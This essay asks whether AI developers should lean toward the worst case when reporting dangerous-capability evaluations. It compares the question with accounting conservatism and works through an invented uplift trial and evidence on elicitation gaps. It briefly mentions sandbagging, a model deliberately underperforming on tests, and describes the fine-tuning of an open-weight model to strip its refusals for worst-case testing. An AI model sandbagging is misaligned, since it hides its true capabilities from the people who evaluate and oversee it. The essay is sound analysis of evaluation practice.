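# Should AI developers lean toward the worst case when they report dangerous capabilities?

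## Where caution can enter a report on a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run them on their most advanced models, publish the results, and rely on those results to decide how heavily to guard a model. The results are uncertain, sometimes very uncertain, so a developer can either report its best estimate of what the model can do or lean toward the more alarming reading, much as a cautious accountant records a likely loss sooner than a likely gain.

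### Tests, documents and thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Testers can't run experiments on harm of that size, so they measure stand-ins for it. For its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, red teaming (in which experts probe a model for dangerous help), and uplift trials. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The trials measure it directly by giving the model to one group of volunteers and not to another.

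The public learns the results mainly from system cards, which some developers call model cards. Developers publish them with a model to report its test results and their safety decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. About 30 pages cover the catastrophic risks in the company's safety policy, and much of the rest covers the model's everyday behavior and its scores on ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a list of safety findings, and the first is that the model has reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability.

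A risk report is a periodic document with a wider scope, in which a developer argues how large the risk from all its models is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, on a schedule separate from the company's model releases. In each report, Anthropic must describe how its models might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Other developers publish far less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared the documents that eight developers had issued with their 2025 models and found no mention of biological or cyber tests for the models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

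A test result can trigger stronger safeguards if it shows that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of capability that the developer names in advance in its safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds in nine of twelve developers' policies. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI may then release it only with strong safeguards. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development.

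These definitions describe what could happen in the world, and a test score alone can't establish whether a model meets them. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score at which the model may have reached the level. The results then go to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The panel can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper study, and top executives can accept or reject its advice. Anthropic now gives little advance detail on which tests it will use to decide and relies on written argument instead. People at both companies therefore have some discretion in deciding whether a model's scores mean it has reached a level.

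### Four points of entry

A developer can be more or less cautious in how it draws out a model's ability, interprets the score, classifies the model, and words its public statement.

The score itself depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, added tools, extra training or more attempts. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software it has, to approach the high end of what an attacker could extract. Even then it treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer, though the company thought a large underestimate unlikely.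 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers often get days rather than weeks, and can often only query the model and read its answers. These limits make it easier to miss a capability, but a tester with no time to rerun a test may also overstate what the model can do.

Hard elicitation therefore mostly serves accuracy, because testers can't learn what a determined attacker could do with a model unless they test it as that attacker would. They lean toward the worst case only when they give the model help that no attacker could get.

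Caution can next enter when someone interprets the score. If the result comes with a range, they can use the middle or the more alarming end. A developer can also set an alert threshold below the level that concerns it, as Google DeepMind does. Its policy is based on Critical Capability Levels, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the Critical Capability Level. Some scores are hard to interpret at all. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result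 inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and measured effects on simulated people. A more cautious reader could have counted the same score as crossing the threshold.

The burden of proof matters most in classification, when a developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can wait for proof that the model has the capability, or assume that it does until shown otherwise. A classification is precautionary when the developer treats a model as over the threshold because it cannot rule that out. OpenAI classified GPT-5 this way in biology, while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model met its definition of High. The burden of proof matters more as models improve, because evidence that was once enough to show comfortably that a model was below a threshold no longer is. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus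 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like.

Caution can enter last in the wording of the public statement, where small changes can matter a great deal. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" the ability to help with known biological and chemical weapons. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has" that ability. Only the June wording could still be true if the model it described turned out to lack the ability. OpenAI's wording about Astra changed in a similar way. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model is at the Critical level. By September 1, after more tests, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes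 Astra "meets" the threshold. "Cannot rule out" gives no probability, so a reader in August could not tell from those words whether OpenAI thought the chance was one in ten or better than even.

### Measuring, reporting and acting

People often confuse three kinds of caution. A developer can measure cautiously, by trying hard to elicit the dangerous capability. It can report cautiously, by choosing the more alarming interpretation and wording. It can also act cautiously, by adding safeguards or delaying a release before it is sure these steps are necessary.

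A developer can be cautious in how it tests a model, what it reports, or when it acts, and can do any one of these without the others. A team can push a model as hard as any attacker would and then publish the middle of the resulting range. A developer can also act before making any claim about the model. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has yet made a formal finding. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it set the filters against cyber misuse with a "wider safety margin", accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic did not have to exaggerate what the model could do to justify this, and it reported the cyber test results separately.

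Classification is a difficult case because calling a model "High" both reports a finding about it and triggers safeguards. A developer that wants the safeguards but is unsure of the finding may see no way to get them without asserting it. Much of the pressure to lean toward the worst case comes from this. Wording such as "we are treating the model as High" relieves some of that pressure, provided readers notice that it differs from saying the model is High.

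### Which way "conservative" leans

Accountants call a set of books conservative when it understates good news because they required stronger evidence to record a gain than to record a loss. Accounting scholars call this practice asymmetric verification. In a report on dangerous capabilities, the bad news is that the model is more capable, so a developer writing a conservative report deliberately leans toward the more dangerous reading of uncertain evidence. In a neutral report, the developer gives its best estimate and the uncertainty around it, with no deliberate lean. The analogy is a little odd because developers also sell capability, and the same skill at laboratory problems can be a selling point in one chapter of a system card and a warning in another.

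AI researchers also use "conservative" in the opposite sense. Some describe capability evaluations as conservatively biased, meaning that the tests underestimate risk, because the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. This matches everyday speech, in which a conservative estimate of a crowd is a low one. OpenAI uses the word for a high estimate when it discusses sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. If testers cannot overcome sandbagging, they are to use "a conservative upper bound" of the results. Two people can therefore agree that an evaluation was conservative and disagree about whether the true danger is likely to be larger or smaller than the published figure. For the question of how developers should report, the relevant sense is the accounting one, in which conservative means leaning toward danger.

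### An invented result

Suppose a developer recruits 120 novices to attempt a laboratory task that stands in for a step in making a weapon, and gives half of them access to the model. Of the 60 novices with the model, 12 finish the task, compared with 6 of the 60 without it. Novices with the model finish twice as often, and the threshold in the developer's policy is three times as often.

Only 18 people finished, so the estimate is imprecise. The usual interval is calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/12 − 1/60 + 1/6 − 1/60), or about 0.465. Going 1.645 standard errors to either side of the logarithm of 2 and converting back gives a 90% interval from 0.93 to 4.3. The data are therefore consistent with anything from the model slightly hindering novices to making them about four times as successful.

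If we treat the trial as the only evidence and assume that the true uplift follows a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the uplift follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of 2. The threshold of 3 lies 0.87 standard errors above the center, so the model has about a 19% chance of exceeding it. The chance that the model gives novices no help at all is about 7%.

The developer could publish any of these sentences:

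| Form | Published sentence |
|---|---|
| Bare best estimate | "Novices with the model finished the task twice as often as novices without it, which is below our threshold of 3." |
| Conservative report | "The model may make novices more than four times as likely to finish the task, and we cannot rule out that it exceeds our threshold of 3." |
| Estimate with its probability | "Our best estimate is that the model doubles novices' success (90% interval 0.93 to 4.3), and we put the chance that it exceeds our threshold of 3 at about 19%." |

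All of these statements are true. A reader of the bare estimate would probably conclude that the model is safely under the line, and would be wrong about one time in five. The conservative sentence depends on a standard of proof that the reader never sees. A developer that required 80% confidence could narrowly rule out an uplift above 3, since the chance of one is 19%, but a developer that required 90% could not, because its upper limit would be about 3.6. With the same data, one company would clear its model and the other would issue a warning.

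None of these sentences can make up for a weak test. If the testers had given the volunteers a version of the model that refused half their questions, the whole interval, including the 19%, would probably be too low. The 19% figure also doesn't determine what to do, since a developer could publish it and add every safeguard it has or none at all.

There are three main positions on what the developer should do with a result like this. The first is that it should err on the side of reporting danger, because missing a real capability could do far more harm than a false alarm. The second is that it should publish its best estimate and the uncertainty, because a deliberate lean distorts the information others need to make their own decisions. The third is that it should publish the same neutral estimate but put the caution into its rule for acting, by deciding in advance how small a chance of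 crossing the threshold will trigger the safeguards.

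## The case for leaning toward the worst case

### Unequal losses

The simplest argument for a conservative report is that understating a dangerous capability is far more harmful than overstating it. If a developer overstates what its model can do, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards, and the model refuses ordinary questions from some biologists and security engineers. If it understates what the model can do, it may release something that helps an attacker kill thousands of people.

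A little decision theory turns this difference into a rule. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the extra loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the developer adds safeguards, it wastes C only when the model is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it goes without them, the expected cost is pL. Safeguards therefore pay when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

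p > C / (C + L)

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as needless safeguards, the developer should add safeguards when the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is above 1/21, or 4.8%. In the invented trial with 120 novices, that chance was 19%, so the developer should add them even though it thinks the model is probably under the threshold. The expected loss is 0.81C with the safeguards and 3.8C without them, where C is the loss from needless safeguards.

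The ratio of 20 is made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. At 19%, safeguards are worth having whenever the loss from a missed danger (L) is more than about 4.3 times the cost of a false alarm (C). L is easy to overstate, because a model over the threshold causes a disaster only if somebody tries to misuse it and succeeds. Still, even a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage, which is on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, is an expected loss of $2 billion. C can also be large if caution means a long delay or hinders medical research.

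However, the formula justifies only the cautious action, not a report that leans toward the worst case, because it doesn't take into account what the developer publishes. The developer enters its honest estimate of 19% and gets a decision. If it first raised that estimate to 40% to be safe, it would count the same difference in consequences twice.

A related calculation does bear on the report itself. Suppose the developer can publish only one number, and each unit by which it is too low does nine times as much damage as each unit by which it is too high. Each small increase in the number then prevents nine units of damage if the true value is higher and adds one unit if the true value is lower. The number is worth raising until the chance that the true value is higher has fallen to one in ten, since nine times one-tenth equals one times nine-tenths. The best number is therefore the 90th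 percentile of the developer's own estimate. In the invented trial, this is an uplift of about 3.6, although the middle estimate is 2.

With the 20-to-1 ratio, the same reasoning gives the 95.2nd percentile, or about 4.3. A reader who knows nothing about probability, and demands safeguards whenever the published uplift exceeds 3, will then demand them exactly when the chance that the true uplift exceeds 3 is above 4.8%. That matches the cutoff formula, but the reader doesn't have to calculate anything. This is probably the best version of the argument, because many people who hear about a test result will hear only one figure or one label.

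Leaning toward the worst case works only if readers take the figure at face value. A reader who took 3.6 for the middle of the range, with the same spread around it, would put the chance of crossing the threshold at 66%. A cautious reader who then added the same margin again would prepare for an uplift of 6.6. Readers also face different decisions, and no single lean suits all of them. A health agency dividing a fixed budget between AI-assisted attacks and natural outbreaks can do harm by overestimating either one, so a number chosen for a 9-to-1 ratio would mislead it.

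A developer doesn't have to publish just one number in a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. Classification is closer to what the calculation assumes, since a model either gets the stronger safeguards or doesn't. The percentile result therefore supports precautionary classification more than inflating the estimates published alongside it.

### What companies gain from good news

In both calculations, the developer is honest about its own estimate. Accountants can't assume that the managers whose figures they check are honest, because managers know more about their company than its investors do and often gain when its results look good.

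*Asymmetric Timeliness in Earnings* (Jackson, Shan and Taylor, 2020) tested an explanation of accounting conservatism that the scholar Ross Watts gave in 2003. If managers can record hoped-for gains early, they may collect excessive pay or keep investing in bad projects before anyone can prove them wrong. Investors protect themselves by demanding stronger evidence for gains than for losses. Lenders have a particular reason to want this. They get the same repayment from a thriving company as from an adequate one but lose money if the company fails, so early news of a loss is much more useful to them than early news of a gain.

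This is asymmetric verification, and some accounting rules require it. When a company buys another for more than the value of its identifiable assets, it records the difference as goodwill. American rules require the company to write goodwill down if the purchase disappoints, but forbid it to write goodwill up if the purchase does better than expected.

Basu (1997), in *The conservatism principle and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings*, devised the standard test for this lean. Share prices respond quickly to good and bad news alike, so a company's stock return over a year is a rough measure of how good the year's news was. Basu then measured how much of that news appeared in the same year's earnings, using this regression:

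X/P = α₀ + α₁D + β₀R + β₁(D × R) + ε

Here X is earnings per share, P is the share price at the start of the year, and R is the stock return. D equals 1 if the return was negative and 0 otherwise, and ε is the part of earnings that the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient β₀ measures how strongly earnings follow good news. β₁ measures how much more strongly they follow bad news, and it should be zero if accountants treat good and bad news alike.

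Basu's estimates, which Jackson and colleagues compare with their own, were 0.059 for β₀ and 0.216 for β₁. For a share that began the year at $100, a 10% rise in price was associated with about 59 cents more in earnings. A 10% fall was associated with about $2.75 less, because the two coefficients are added together when the news is bad. Earnings in this regression were between four and five times as sensitive to bad news as to good news, and Basu puts the figure at between two and six overall. The equation explained only about 10% of the variation in earnings.

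This lean has since grown. Using 216,536 annual results of American companies from 1970 to 2019, Jackson and colleagues found that β₁ rose from 0.094 in the 1970s to 0.375 in the 2010s, even as standard-setters were dropping conservatism from their stated principles. For about a third of these results, they could also split earnings into parts that move with the whole market, move with the industry, or are specific to the company. As Watts's explanation predicts, almost all of the asymmetry was in the company-specific part, which outsiders find hardest to check.

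Other scholars doubt that β₁ measures what Basu thought. Dietrich, Muller and Riedl (2007), in *Asymmetric timeliness tests of accounting conservatism*, showed that Basu's regression can find conservatism in data that contain none. Ball, Kothari and Nikolaev (2013), in *Econometrics of the Basu Asymmetric Timeliness Coefficient and Accounting Conservatism*, defended it with a formal model of how news reaches a company's accounts. In their model, the regression detects conservatism only where it exists, other things being equal, though the size of β₁ also depends on factors such as how diversified the company is. But Dutta and Patatoukas (2017), in *Identifying Conditional Conservatism in Financial Accounting Data*, used a different model and predicted a positive β₁ even without conservatism.

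I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 0.216, then, but the goodwill rule alone shows that accountants do lean.

A regression of earnings on returns can't show whether anyone benefits from conservative accounting. IESE Insight's *The benefits of recording losses first* summarizes a study by Juan Manuel García Lara, Beatriz García Osma and Fernando Peñalva that comes closer. They used more than 63,000 observations of American stocks from 1977 to 2007. In the year after a company's accounting became more conservative, analysts' forecasts of its results became more accurate and agreed more with each other, and the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell its shares narrowed. This suggests that leaning toward the worst case can leave outsiders better informed, though a company that changes its accounting may well be changing in other ways.

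In *Conservatism as a Defining Principle for Accounting*, Penman (2016) argues that some bias is informative in itself. Penman's example is money that customers owe. Suppose they owe $100, the company expects to collect $95, and investors want a 5% return for bearing the risk that it collects less. Penman would record the debt at $95 divided by 1.05, or about $90.50. This figure is deliberately below the best estimate of the cash, so investors can see that the cash is uncertain. If the uncertainty is great enough, the accountant records nothing until the customer pays. Penman rejects "gratuitous" bias, meaning bias unrelated to the risks of the business.

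This is a good defense of conservative accounting, but it applies poorly to capability tests. In the example, $95 is still the best estimate of what the customers will pay, and $90.50 is what an uncertain promise of $95 is worth to someone who dislikes risk. A test result is like the $95 estimate, while the discount for risk is like the costs C and L, which are taken into account when someone decides what to do about the result.

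Watts's argument applies better to AI developers. A developer that wants to release a model knows how hard its testers pushed and which awkward results they explained away, and readers mostly don't. If it finds that the model is below a threshold, it can release sooner and with cheaper safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic leave the final classification partly to judgment, so an executive's optimism can affect it. The results also concern one company's product and are hard for outsiders to check, and Jackson and colleagues found that accountants lean most toward the worst case under those conditions.

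Under asymmetric verification, a developer might need 90% confidence to record that a model is below a capability threshold, but much less to record that it may be above. The developer in the invented trial would then have to treat its model as possibly above the threshold. It would not have to change the estimate of 2 or the probability of 19%, because the rule only sets how much evidence each conclusion needs.

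The comparison with accounting has weak points. Developers sell capability, so they have some interest in reporting that a model is dangerously capable, as well as in reporting that it is safe. Errors from accounting conservatism also get corrected over time, which may not happen with a capability report. Penman notes that a company's total earnings over its whole life equal its total cash flows, so a gain that accountants leave out of this year's books appears in a later year, when the money arrives. An overstated capability has no date by which the error must show up. If nobody misuses the model, the public may never learn whether it was harmless or the safeguards worked.

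The more serious difference is who applies the standard. A company's managers must satisfy outside auditors and follow rules they did not write. A developer that leans toward the worst case usually decides for itself how far to lean, using the same discretion that made its estimate suspect. Watts's argument therefore supports a fixed standard of evidence, preferably one that an outsider checks, much more than it supports a developer's voluntary pessimism.

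### Scores as floors

The unequal harms of understating and overstating a capability are a reason to depart from a best estimate, and so is the self-interest of managers. Because elicitation has limits, the apparent best estimate may also be too low, in which case leaning upward corrects an error.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that completing a task shows that a model has an ability, but failing does not show that it lacks one. The testers may have used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, and they have no reliable way to tell whether that caused the failure. In the paper's example, which is now old, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of the problems in a test of exploiting a common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it succeeded on 71% at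 the first attempt. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of how academic papers describe AI, argues that a reported capability claim that leaves out how testers drew out the capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Suppose the developer in the invented trial knows from past work that better elicitation typically raises a model's uplift by a quarter. Its best estimate of the uplift is then 2.5, and with the same spread, the chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 19% to 35%. Reporting 35% is neutral, though it looks conservative to someone who sees only the raw data. Reporting 19% would lean toward the conclusion that the model is safe.

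Much of the recent evidence on the size of these gaps concerns computing budgets, which testers usually measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to run cyberattack tests on far larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. The larger runs cost only about $10 each on average, and the expense comes from repeating them over many tasks.

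The gap looks wider when AISI measures models by the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for the best models on narrow cyber tasks, this length rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

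These results are from cybersecurity, and results in other subjects look different. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests outside cybersecurity. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and compared their performance with the amount of inference compute typical of published evaluations to their performance with much more.

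| Test | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
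| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two large gains varied a great deal between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Even so, the range of gains is too wide for a uniform correction. Adding 12 points to every score would roughly fix the mathematics result but badly distort the medical one. AISI suggests that extra attempts help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and this probably explains part of the difference. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, while someone in a laboratory may wait days.

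Elicitation involves more than computing budgets. An attacker who can download a model can also retrain it, so OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before making it available for anyone to download in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

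In biology, the retrained model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on one set of written questions because it declined to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' baseline. The training made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model had never refused the tests and failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor use of time. The team tried several other methods, but none added more than four points. In both subjects, the retrained models performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either.

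The experiment is some of the best evidence that scores can be far too low, but it is also a good objection to leaning toward the worst case. OpenAI did not have to guess how much more dangerous the retrained model might be, because it could measure most of the difference and report it. A developer that leaned toward the worst case by habit would have overstated the cyber result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better, but the remaining gap is smaller and better understood than the one they started with.

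However, past gaps between measured and actual capability don't reliably predict the gap for the next model. Extra effort did little for gpt-oss on cyber tasks in mid-2025, but AISI found that models released from November of that year used large budgets much better than earlier models did. McFadyen and colleagues also found that, on most of their tests, newer models reached harder problems when given larger budgets. A correction based on last year's models may therefore be too small. This is the strongest reason to think that an honest estimate should be higher than the measured score, even after careful testing.

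Test scores can also overstate the danger. A score is a lower bound on a model's ability at the test task, but that task is only a stand-in for the harm. Most of the biology tests for gpt-oss were harmless substitutes for steps in making a weapon, and the simulated networks in its cyber tests were simpler than those of real companies. Barnett and Thiergart, who are generally pessimistic about evaluations, concede that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. A model can pass all of these tests and still be of little use to an attacker. Chance can also push a score above the model's true success rate.

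Testers can also give a model too much help. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each submitted answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. They also counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most of the tests. The right figure to use depends on whether an attacker would recognize a correct answer.

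A more basic difficulty is that there may be no maximum score for the developer to report. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance on two simulated networks kept rising with the computing budget, and the institute saw no plateau. The worst case then depends on how much the attacker can spend. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish each result as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. McFadyen and colleagues would go further and report the score at a range of budgets, to show what both rich and poor attackers could do. For a threshold about novices, the relevant score is the one at a budget a novice could afford, and at $10 a run that budget may be larger than the usual test allows.

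## The case for reporting the best estimate

Accountants often lean toward bad news, but the boards that write their rules have declined to make this a general principle. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the rules that public companies follow in nearly 120 countries, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American ones. Each board also publishes a conceptual framework, which sets out the principles behind its rules. The boards and their critics have argued for years over whether those principles should include prudence, or caution under uncertainty. Much of the argument applies to any report on something uncertain.

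### Prudence dropped and restored

The international accounting framework of 1989 called for prudence in estimating uncertain amounts, such as the number of warranty claims customers would make. Companies were to take enough care not to overstate assets and income, or understate liabilities and expenses. The same paragraph, which IASB staff reprinted in *Prudence* (2014), also forbade "the creation of hidden reserves or excessive provisions". A reserve, or provision, is an amount a company deducts from its profit now for a cost it expects to pay later. Some accountants nevertheless took the call for prudence as an instruction to lean toward bad news.

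In 2010 the two boards issued a joint text that left prudence out. The IASB explains why in the commentary published with the *Conceptual Framework* of its parent body, the IFRS Foundation. It thought prudence conflicted with neutrality, which forbids slanting information to make readers react favorably or unfavorably. The 1989 text had banned deliberate misstatement, but the board concluded that even with that ban, "an admonition to be prudent is likely to lead to a bias". A company that understates its assets in one year also often overstates its performance in a later one, which the board called "a result that cannot be described as prudent or neutral".

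Some commenters on the drafts objected that bias can be useful, because a slanted figure may be more relevant to some readers. Others thought neutrality was impossible, since companies publish reports to influence decisions. The board replied that information can influence people and still be neutral. It stops being neutral when someone slants it to push readers toward a decision chosen in advance. By that test, a developer is not being neutral when it raises its estimate of a model's danger so that readers will demand safeguards, even if the safeguards are a good idea.

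The IASB reopened its framework in 2012, this time without FASB. It didn't ask a separate question about prudence in its 2013 discussion paper, but many people commented on prudence anyway. Those who wanted to restore it argued that managers are naturally optimistic, that investors care more about losses than gains, and that the financial crisis had shown the need for caution. Their opponents answered that readers already know managers are optimistic and adjust for it. Some added that caution is a job for the investors and regulators who analyze a company.

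In 2018 the board restored the word "prudence", but only in the sense of "cautious prudence", which means taking care over every uncertain judgment. It did not adopt "asymmetric prudence", which means recording losses sooner than gains. In the final text of the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, the board forbids companies to overstate or understate assets. It also denies that prudence implies "a systematic need for more persuasive evidence" for gains than for losses, a form of asymmetric prudence called asymmetric verification. FASB made no matching change to its own text.

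The board refused the asymmetry for several reasons. A general rule against recording gains before a sale would hide changes in value investors need to know about, especially for financial instruments. According to the IFRS Foundation commentary, a rule that let companies record an asset below an unbiased estimate would produce figures that "cannot provide a faithful representation". The board noted in its 2015 draft, reprinted in the IASB's *Prudence* (2016), that it would have to decide "how much bias is appropriate". Supporters of asymmetry had not agreed on what it required, and the staff expected companies to apply it to different degrees, which would make their accounts harder to compare.

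This last difficulty is especially serious for AI developers because they have no common rule on how far to lean toward the worst case. In the invented trial with 120 novices, two developers with the same data reached opposite conclusions because they required different levels of confidence. If both published their best estimate and its uncertainty, a reader could see that the models were equally dangerous.

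Patrick Finnegan, a board member who dissented from the draft, thought that even the compromise of cautious prudence would introduce bias and confuse the people who prepare accounts. A commentator in Disclosure Hub's *The IASB's conceptual framework* thought the new paragraph said "just about nothing", since none of the rules recommends a lack of caution.

### Rules that lean anyway

The stronger objection is that the board's own rules often lean toward caution. Under the international standard on uncertain liabilities and assets, for example, a company being sued records a liability if it will probably have to pay, but a company that is suing records an asset only if it is virtually certain to receive the money. The standard on revenue lets companies count some variable payments only when they are highly probable, because investors told the board that they dislike revenue that later has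 to be reversed.

Wagenhofer (2015), an accounting professor at the University of Graz, points to Richard Barker and Anne McGeachin's long list of accounting rules that treat gains and losses differently. Some date from after 2010, when the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) had already rejected prudence. Wagenhofer argues that without a principle of asymmetry, these rules become ad hoc exceptions. According to the IASB's *Asymmetry in treating gains and losses* (2016), about a third of those who supported the return of prudence wanted the framework to acknowledge that gains and losses may need different treatment. The board partly granted this in its 2018 text, which allows an individual rule to be asymmetric if this gives readers the most relevant information and still describes the company faithfully.

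The objectors are right that accountants lean toward the worst case, but the lawsuit rule only changes how sure a company must be before it records a gain or loss. A company that expects to pay $10 million in damages still records $10 million, not $20 million. The equivalent for an AI developer is to require stronger evidence to classify a model as safe than to classify it as dangerous, while leaving the estimate of the model's capability unchanged.

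Wagenhofer also points out that the board wants caution to offset managers' optimism, which suggests that a lopsided rule may sometimes be needed to get a neutral result. If a developer's staff consistently underestimate their models, telling them to be neutral may still produce an optimistic report. Correcting for that optimism would make the estimate more accurate, provided someone knows roughly how large it is. An arbitrary correction could leave the report just as wrong in the other direction.

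### An overstated reserve

A small example shows the reversal that worried the boards. A company sells appliances in year 1 and expects to pay $10 million in warranty claims on them in year 2. With that estimate, its profit in year 1 is $40 million. Business then gets worse, and profit in year 2 is $37 million.

Suppose the company had instead set aside $16 million, to be safe. Its year 1 profit would be $6 million lower. When the claims came to $10 million as expected, it would have $6 million left over, which it would add to its profit in year 2.

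| Reserve set aside in year 1 | Year 1 profit | Year 2 profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (best estimate) | $40 million | $37 million | $77 million |
| $16 million (overstated) | $34 million | $43 million | $77 million |

The total is the same, but an investor who looked only at the trend would think the company had grown by about a quarter in a year when its business shrank. The first year's report understated the company's results and the second year's overstated them. The IASB staff gave this as a reason against systematic bias, warning that excessive provisions in one period can hide poor performance later. Managers can also create this effect on purpose by building up a reserve in a good year and using it in a bad one.

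### The hidden step between two models

By analogy with the accounting case, an early warning about one AI model could hide a real change in the next. The figures are invented.

In the novice trial, the best estimate of the uplift is 2, the threshold is 3, and the model has a 19% chance of exceeding it. The developer announces that it cannot rule out that the model is over the threshold, and classifies it as over. A year later it tests a successor and gets a best estimate of 6. With the same spread, the chance of exceeding the threshold is now 93%. The classification is the same, so anyone who follows the classifications sees no change. Yet the developer's models have gone from probably below the threshold to almost certainly above it, which is the change the threshold was set to detect. The IFRS Foundation framework covers this in its principle of comparability: "like things must look alike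 and different things must look different."

If the first model's safeguards are strong enough for the second, the hidden step may do little harm to users or the public. It does more harm to people who need to know when the change happened. A health agency might have been waiting for a real crossing before spending money on extra defenses, and a researcher who used the classifications to measure progress would date the crossing a year too early. The developer might also miss a chance to check whether safeguards designed for a possible danger are adequate for a model that actually is dangerous.

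An attentive reader can tell from careful wording, like Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and then Mythos 5.1, that something has changed, but even someone skimming would notice a probability that rose from 19% to 93%.

Inflated figures don't hide growth in the same way, as long as the developer always inflates them by the same factor. If it reported the 90th percentile both times, it would publish about 3.6 and then 10.9, and readers would still see that uplift had tripled. But changing the margin can hide growth. Suppose the successor's best estimate is 2.8 instead, and the developer, now more confident in its tests, reports that figure without a margin. The published uplift falls from 3.6 to 2.8, while the developer's own estimate rises from 2 to 2.8. Readers would think the new model was safer, just as the appliance company's investors thought its business was growing.

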